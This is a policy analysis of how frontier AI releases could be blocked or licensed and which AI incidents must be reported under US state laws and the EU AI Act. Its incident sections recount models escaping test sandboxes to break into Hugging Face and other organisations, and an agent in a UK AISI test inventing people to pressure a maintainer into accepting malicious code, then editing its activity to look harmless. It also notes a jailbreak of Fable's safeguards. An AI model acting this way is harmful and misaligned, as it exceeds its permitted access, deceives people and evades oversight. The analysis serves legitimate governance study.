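Suppose Heron's developer stops waiting for patches and announces that Heron will go on general sale on Monday. No US law clearly lets an agency stop the release, although the Commerce Department found a way to stop Anthropic in June. EU officials could order the developer to withdraw Heron, but probably only after the launch.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

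Rules for release differ in who decides and who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. At one extreme, the developer decides alone. A law can leave the decision with the developer but require it to publish safety rules and follow them. A law can also require the developer to wait for an outside evaluation, but allow the release whatever the result. A stronger law lets the government block a release if it shows that the model is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer must show that the model is safe enough before releasing it.

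| Design | Burden of proof | Speed | State capacity needed | Likely error | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | None | Immediate | Almost none | Releasing a dangerous model to beat a rival | US federal law, including the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 |
| Developer follows its own published rules | Regulator must prove a broken promise | Immediate | Lawyers and some technical staff | Vague promises that permit almost any release | California's SB 53 |
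| Developer waits for an evaluation | None, but the developer may have to answer the findings | Weeks | Enough testers for every major launch | Release despite a warning | None in US law; OpenAI has proposed it |
| Government may block | Government must show danger | Quick release, slower block | Testers, investigators and lawyers | Acting too late | EU AI Act |
| Developer needs a licence | Developer must show safety | Possibly months | Enough staff to decide every application | Holding back safe models | New drugs and airliners |

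China comes closest to licensing AI. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register, though the assessment is largely about banned content.

The burden of proof matters because safety tests are often inconclusive. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that Heron would enable a major attack. The attack would cost $10 billion, and holding back a safe model would cost $100 million. Releasing Heron would then cost $1 billion on average, and holding it back would cost $90 million, because there is a 90% chance that it is safe. With these figures, holding Heron back costs less on average whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. But a government that had to prove an attack more likely than not would lose in court, and Heron would go on sale.

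A real regulator would have to guess all three numbers. If the attack were only ten times as bad as the delay, the break-even chance would rise to about 9%. That is still far below "more likely than not", a standard that makes sense only if delaying a safe release is about as bad as allowing a dangerous one.

### What the EU can do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so Heron would qualify.

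The EU AI Office can test models, fine developers and require changes, and the last of these powers lets it stop a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can require changes when it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. It can tell the developer to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

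Despite these powers, the developer can launch Heron without the Office's approval, and the Office has to build a case before it intervenes. It prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". Talks can get a missing document supplied with little effort, but they would be a slow response to a model that people were already using to commit crimes.

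The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

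In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, a step still far short of a recall. The Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The Office may also struggle to use its powers quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each investigation needed six of them, six simultaneous investigations would leave nobody for routine work.

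### The order against Mythos and Fable

The US government stopped two models much faster. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. The government uses these letters to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. This letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign Anthropic employee in San Francisco.

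Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The NSA had been using Mythos and was also affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and what happened next. Sacks said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts.

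Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on eight other models. All of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

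On 26 June, Lutnick exempted about 100 trusted partner organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

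Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified an emergency order.

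Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting one. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. A shared scale would let officials explain why they acted against one model and not another. But developers shouldn't have the final say on it, because they would benefit from a scale that rated most jailbreaks as minor.

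### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The government had never before cited that risk to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A Canadian hospital that used Fable, for example, would have lost access to it.

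It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software didn't count if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users receive its answers but not its weights.

The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay compares this with software, where an engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Even so, the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover that version.

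Rozenshtein also considers the argument that an individual answer might be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a hacking tool. He thinks the government had a plausible legal framework, though the argument fits a ban on certain answers better than a ban on both models. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which lawmakers probably would not have done if they thought the power already existed.

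No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Commerce Department could therefore still send another letter.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He pointed to CAISI for the risk assessment, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI had little influence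 on the decision.

When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer thinking of skipping the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 now has to take those tools into account.

The June order imposed a licence requirement after the launch, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had published no test for it to pass. A government that can stop a model in one evening could prevent a disaster or make an expensive mistake, and outsiders can't tell which happened in June without the evidence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile and argues it undermines safety efforts elsewhere.

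### Seven proposals

All of these proposals date from 2026. The second column gives what would set each one in motion.

| Proposal | Trigger | Standard of proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Public release of one of the most capable models | None | Government evaluates and recommends fixes; developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Government blocks or delays release; fines tied to revenue |
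| Hassabis's oversight body (July) | Planned release of a frontier model | Results of tests for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | None at first; later, possibly no US release without testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | A catastrophic incident | That the incident happened | Homeland Security orders the developer to slow or shut down the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Superintelligent AI, or a system with listed "precursor" traits | That the system fits the definition | Ban, plus a pause on advanced development |
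| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A model that the government wants to block | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Block |
| Amodei's plan (November) | Risky training, or a much stronger model that is ready to help build the next | Risk, for a block; none for the wait | Government blocks training; wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory once CAISI had the staff for it. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and developers submitted three models, one model a month could be released without CAISI's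 evaluation.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late. She also recommends giving CAISI enough funding to keep up, and notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year, roughly seven to ten times its current budget. Pay could still be a problem because CAISI would compete with AI companies for the same experts.

Even a finished evaluation could not stop Heron's release. Khan accepts that this limit is legitimate because it prevents a single government censor from deciding what a company can release to its customers. A published warning would still embarrass the developer and help victims sue it. But a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, so she considers the lack of power to stop a release the design's weakest point for the worst risks.

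The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI's tests were ready, California's rules would disappear years before anything replaced them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the framework published with it went further in June. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could act on their findings. Quartz (2026) reported the plan's thresholds, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported its standard of proof. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted protection against political favouritism. He received the export letter two days after the framework was published.

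The company's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, set a much higher bar. The government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If Heron could guide someone through six months of work on a biological weapon, the risk would be catastrophic, but a judge might not call it imminent until the fifth month. Safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would change.

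Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes controls at an earlier stage. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent testing body that the industry would pay for. He based it partly on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), testing would be voluntary at first but might become a condition of release in the United States, which would make it close to licensing. Hassabis cited the restrictions on Mythos and Fable as a reason for predictable procedures. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new body would answer to the US securities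 regulator.

The AI Kill Switch Act is one of two bills in Congress with very different aims. Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The act would apply after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). By then, proof of harm would be easy to find, but much of the damage would be done. A shutdown order would also have no effect on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

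A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the most powerful AI systems outright and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Whether a system was banned would depend on the list of precursor traits, and a developer could not get an exception by showing that its system was safe. Reason, a libertarian magazine, claimed in a November 2026 headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI".

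### The case for licensing, and the objections

The best argument for licensing is that some releases are irreversible. If Heron's developer publishes the weights on Monday and the government proves on Friday that Heron can design a nerve agent, it is too late to withdraw the weights. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours.

The developer also has most of the evidence, so a government that must prove a model is dangerous has to get that evidence from a company with reasons to withhold it. If the developer needed a licence, it would have to provide the evidence before it could release the model.

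The most common objection to licensing is delay. Hospitals and software companies would wait longer for useful tools, and attackers could use other models while defenders waited. A regulator may also be too cautious, because people blame it for disasters it allows but rarely for benefits it delays. Anthropic argued in June that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. A licensing law could reduce these problems with a deadline, a high threshold and an exemption for minor updates. Since no safeguards are perfect, it could also require them to be as strong as those of comparable models on sale.

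A licence could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Khan calls the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to join the leading developers. By current estimates, even a basic audit costs $300,000 or more, which is trivial for OpenAI but not for a company with 20 employees. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt that company, but also a small developer that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Public funding for the tests would help small companies without exempting such a developer.

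Regulatory capture is a related danger, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Only a few companies understand frontier models well, so their employees would help write the tests and might later run the agency. Khan's remedies include published methods, independent checks on them, a public body with the final say, and limits on staff moving between the agency and the companies. She points out that because there are only about five leading developers, government staff could do the evaluations themselves instead of certifying private firms that depend on those developers for income.

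The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use a licence to punish a company they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Judge Rita Lin blocked the label with a preliminary injunction. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that she wrote that the law did not allow a company to be "branded a potential adversary and saboteur" for disagreeing with the government. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) says a court later struck the label down. When the export order came in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

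Supporters of licensing can reply that the June order came without any licensing law. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to allow and block models, Congress should set standards and a proper process. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make favouritism easier to expose, but they wouldn't prevent it, because an official in a licensing system can hurt a company just by not acting on its application. To block a model that is already on sale, the official has to act and give a reason.

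Licensing is therefore much easier to justify for dangerous open-weight models than for closed ones. For a closed model, a government could be allowed to suspend access for perhaps two weeks on reasonable suspicion, then need a court's approval to continue. Under that rule, Anthropic's 18-day suspension would have gone before a judge, and the government would have had to show its evidence.

### Models that never go on sale

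None of these rules helps much if Heron stays inside the company. The developer can give it to thousands of employees, connect it to the internet and have it write the code for its successor without releasing it. Thieves could steal it, and an employee could misuse it.

A ban on selling the models involved would not have stopped the tests that led to the break-ins of 2026. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations after a setup error gave them internet access. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

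A strict release rule could make the problem worse. If a licence takes six months and internal use needs no permission, the developer can spend that time using Heron to build Heron 2. It would lose some sales but gain on its rivals, and outsiders would know less about its best model than they do today.

As an alternative, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that evaluators regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. Under a quarterly schedule, a model finished the day after an assessment could still run for three months before anyone examined it, so developers should also have to notify evaluators before giving a much stronger model internet access or a role in training the next one. If evaluators found a serious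 danger, the government would need powers suited to internal use, such as ordering the company to disconnect the model from the internet. Of the seven proposals, only Amodei's compulsory wait specifically targets the use of a model to build its successor.

The EU's powers over internal models are in dispute. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which seems to leave out OpenAI's unreleased model. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development, so the Commission can argue that it may ask about tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of how far the rules reach.

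Even with clear power over internal use, a regulator would depend on someone telling it what had happened. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

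## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to any government, though Benifei's complaint implies that it should have told the EU before it told the public. Three US states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but only California's was in force in July 2026, and the break-in fits that law's definition badly. The EU's rules are broader, but much about them is open to dispute.

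An incident here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the escape to around 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July.

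Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it and told law enforcement. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, at least nine days after it happened, and made its own announcement on 21 July.

The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys for its services). The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. A week after its announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

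OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and had found all three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

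The intrusions came from six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In the worst case, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that Claude published ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But one model continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer model stopped.

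UK AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agents had not escaped, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It found that the actions caused no real-world harm.

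On 4 August, the day UK AISI published, OpenAI disclosed another break-in. Its models had entered a real website during a test that Irregular ran, an outside firm that had also worked on Anthropic's tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

| Tester | When it happened | Who noticed first | How long the tester took to notice | When the tester went public |
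|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | About 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Nine or ten days from the escape | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic | Up to about three months | 30 July |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | UK AISI | Up to three days | 4 August |

All three testers went public within about a week of finding out. Anthropic took much longer to notice what had happened, and a reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because such deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that never reads its test logs would have nothing to report, so any reporting requirement also needs to require developers to look for incidents.

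### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It can be any of four things:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
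- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the fourth category can cover a near miss. If a foreign spy agency stole Heron's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable under the first. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments in 2025 narrowed some of the California bill's categories to incidents that result in harm.

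The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is far broader than the American one, because it covers a single death or serious property damage well below $1 billion.

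The reporting deadlines also start at different points. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York also uses reasonable belief, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. California's deadline runs from discovery. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) give the starting dates for the two newer laws.

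| Rules | In force | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 (most provisions) | 72 hours | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and its attorney general |
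| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

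The maximum penalties vary widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide revenue, so a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

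### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so the two categories in California's SB 53 that require a death or injury don't apply. The catastrophic risk category is a closer fit, because the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the causes of such risk, and the break-in involved both. But the known damage was far below the law's threshold of more than $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

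That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena take apart piece by piece.

1. **Did the models deceive OpenAI?** They got around its restrictions, but that isn't necessarily deception. The public evidence in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour?** Probably. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment. It did not set out to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.
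3. **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy. Better hacking raises the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident was a long way from mass injury.

On the second point, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

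All three parts have to hold. If each independently had a 60% chance of holding in court, the chance of all three holding would be about 22%. The models may also have fallen below SB 53's computing threshold, as Sam McCandlish's remark about the incident implies.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition is circular. A developer has to report only if its model deceived it, but officials need the report to find out whether that happened.

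The answer would have been just as doubtful in New York and Illinois, but the deadline would have been shorter. If OpenAI formed a reasonable belief on 18 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 21 July, the day of its announcement, and California's on 2 August. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the attack's length at about four and a half days. Hugging Face had already stopped it, so the shorter deadline would mainly have helped other possible victims.

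The EU case is stronger but not certain. No one died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The best arguments would be that the models had exposed personal data, which could breach fundamental rights, or that the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property. In July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer data. The code of practice mentions cyberattacks in its five-day deadline, but OpenAI could argue that this deadline applies only to incidents that are already "serious" under the Act.

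OpenAI could also point to the Act's exclusion for models that are still in research. That argument might work for the prototype, which OpenAI says it never meant to release. It would be much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had scheduled for general release on 9 July.

The other two July cases fit the American definition even less well. Anthropic's models mostly believed that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive the company. At UK AISI, an agent clearly deceived people, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. But those people were strangers on the internet, and the state laws count only deception "against the frontier developer". The laws also require only developers to report, so UK AISI, as the tester, would not have had to report anything.

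Even a clear duty to report would not have given California much information. The state's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. New York's form requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. OpenAI's voluntary post contained far more, but it left out how long the models had operated outside their environment before OpenAI noticed and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask such questions after receiving a report.

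### How pilots report near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

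The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who descends too early, for example, fills in a form with an identification strip at the top. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then return the strip to the pilot, remove details that could identify anyone and add the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

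In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake some other way, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within ten days

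The FAA also can't use the voluntary report itself as evidence for a penalty, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Airlines and pilots must report accidents and certain serious incidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. These counts don't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and the immunity encourages it. A rise in reports about one runway could mean the runway is confusing, or that a local pilots' group recently reminded its members about the form.

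Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer sets up a test badly, and Heron spends a night probing a real company's server without getting in. Under a similar system, she would have ten days to report this to a body that can't fine her or her employer. Other developers would receive an anonymised warning to check for the same mistake. She would get no protection if she had deliberately switched off the monitoring to save time.

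Aviation's reporting system needs changes to work for AI. Removing names hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it wouldn't reliably hide an AI developer, because there are only about five leading ones. Anyone who read that an unreleased model had attacked a popular site for AI models in July would guess that the developer was OpenAI. The body receiving the reports would probably have to combine several cases in each public report, or delay publication until the details were less revealing.

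A pilot worries about losing a licence that the government controls, but an AI engineer has no licence and worries about being fired. Immunity from government fines would do little for the engineer unless the law also stopped her employer from retaliating.

### Harm or near miss, internal or public

The agent in UK AISI's test failed because a maintainer was careful. UK AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". A law based on harm would not require a report of this failure, though a less careful maintainer on another project might have accepted the code. Like United's warning in 1974, such a report is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

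Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event could change people's understanding of the risk. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and failures of safety or security. Stolen model weights and loss of control would always be reportable, even if they caused no harm. Because a short report on a near miss takes a developer very little work, Arnold and Llerena would keep the present narrow definitions only for more burdensome duties.

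Their test is sensible but vague. A developer could honestly say that an escape was no surprise, because models had tried to escape before. A simpler rule for agents would require developers to report whenever one of their models gets into someone else's computer system without permission. This rule would have covered Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's cases without argument about what the model intended. It would not cover failed attempts, like most of those at UK AISI, so the law would need a second trigger for serious ones.

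On paper, the state laws cover internal use. None of the four categories requires the model to be on sale, and California's form includes a question about internal use. But the dangers of internal models have mostly been near misses so far, so the laws' emphasis on injury leaves most of them out. Covino and colleagues noted in July that no federal rule required reports on internal models or incidents. They suggest clarifying that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 applies when a company starts using a model internally, not only when it plans a release.

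A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage testing. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can reduce what it must report by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for those assessments.

### Mandatory or voluntary, public or confidential

The July disclosures went well beyond what any law clearly required. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed its case, and then urged other developers to do the same. This is good evidence for voluntary disclosure, but it comes from companies that chose to disclose. KQED pointed out that month that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose, and Google disclosed its own case in September.

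Voluntary disclosure can penalise honesty, because a company that publishes an incident gets bad headlines it could have avoided by keeping quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that going public would cost Heron's developer $20 million in lost business and that a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding the incident then costs $2 million on average. If the law also fines the developer $1 million when a hidden incident is discovered, the average rises to only $2.1 million. A confidential report that costs $200,000 in staff time is cheaper than either publishing the incident or hiding it.

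A bigger fine would also encourage reporting. With a $600 million fine, hiding the incident would cost $62 million on average, more than even a public report would.

Outsiders can't learn from confidential reports. Hugging Face's public account of the attack let other security teams prepare for a problem they might not have expected. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff had to run an open-weight Chinese model on the company's own computers instead.

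California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an annual summary. Officials may share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. According to the New York State Senate's summary, New York's law goes further, in part by giving wider access to incident reports.

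Readers need different information at different times. Hugging Face needed to know immediately which systems the models had entered. A regulator could wait a few days for a full account, and the public could wait a few weeks, as long as somebody then published one. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple notice during an emergency and the details after dealing with it.

### Protecting the people who report

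A separate chapter of SB 53 protects whistleblowing employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

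An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard of proof, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

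The list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the chapter would not clearly protect a researcher who took a concern to METR. This matters after OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed. The chapter also does not cover the engineer who set up Heron's test badly, unless managing these risks is part of her job, although California's general whistleblower law might protect her. Neither law offers the protection that pilots get for admitting their own mistakes.

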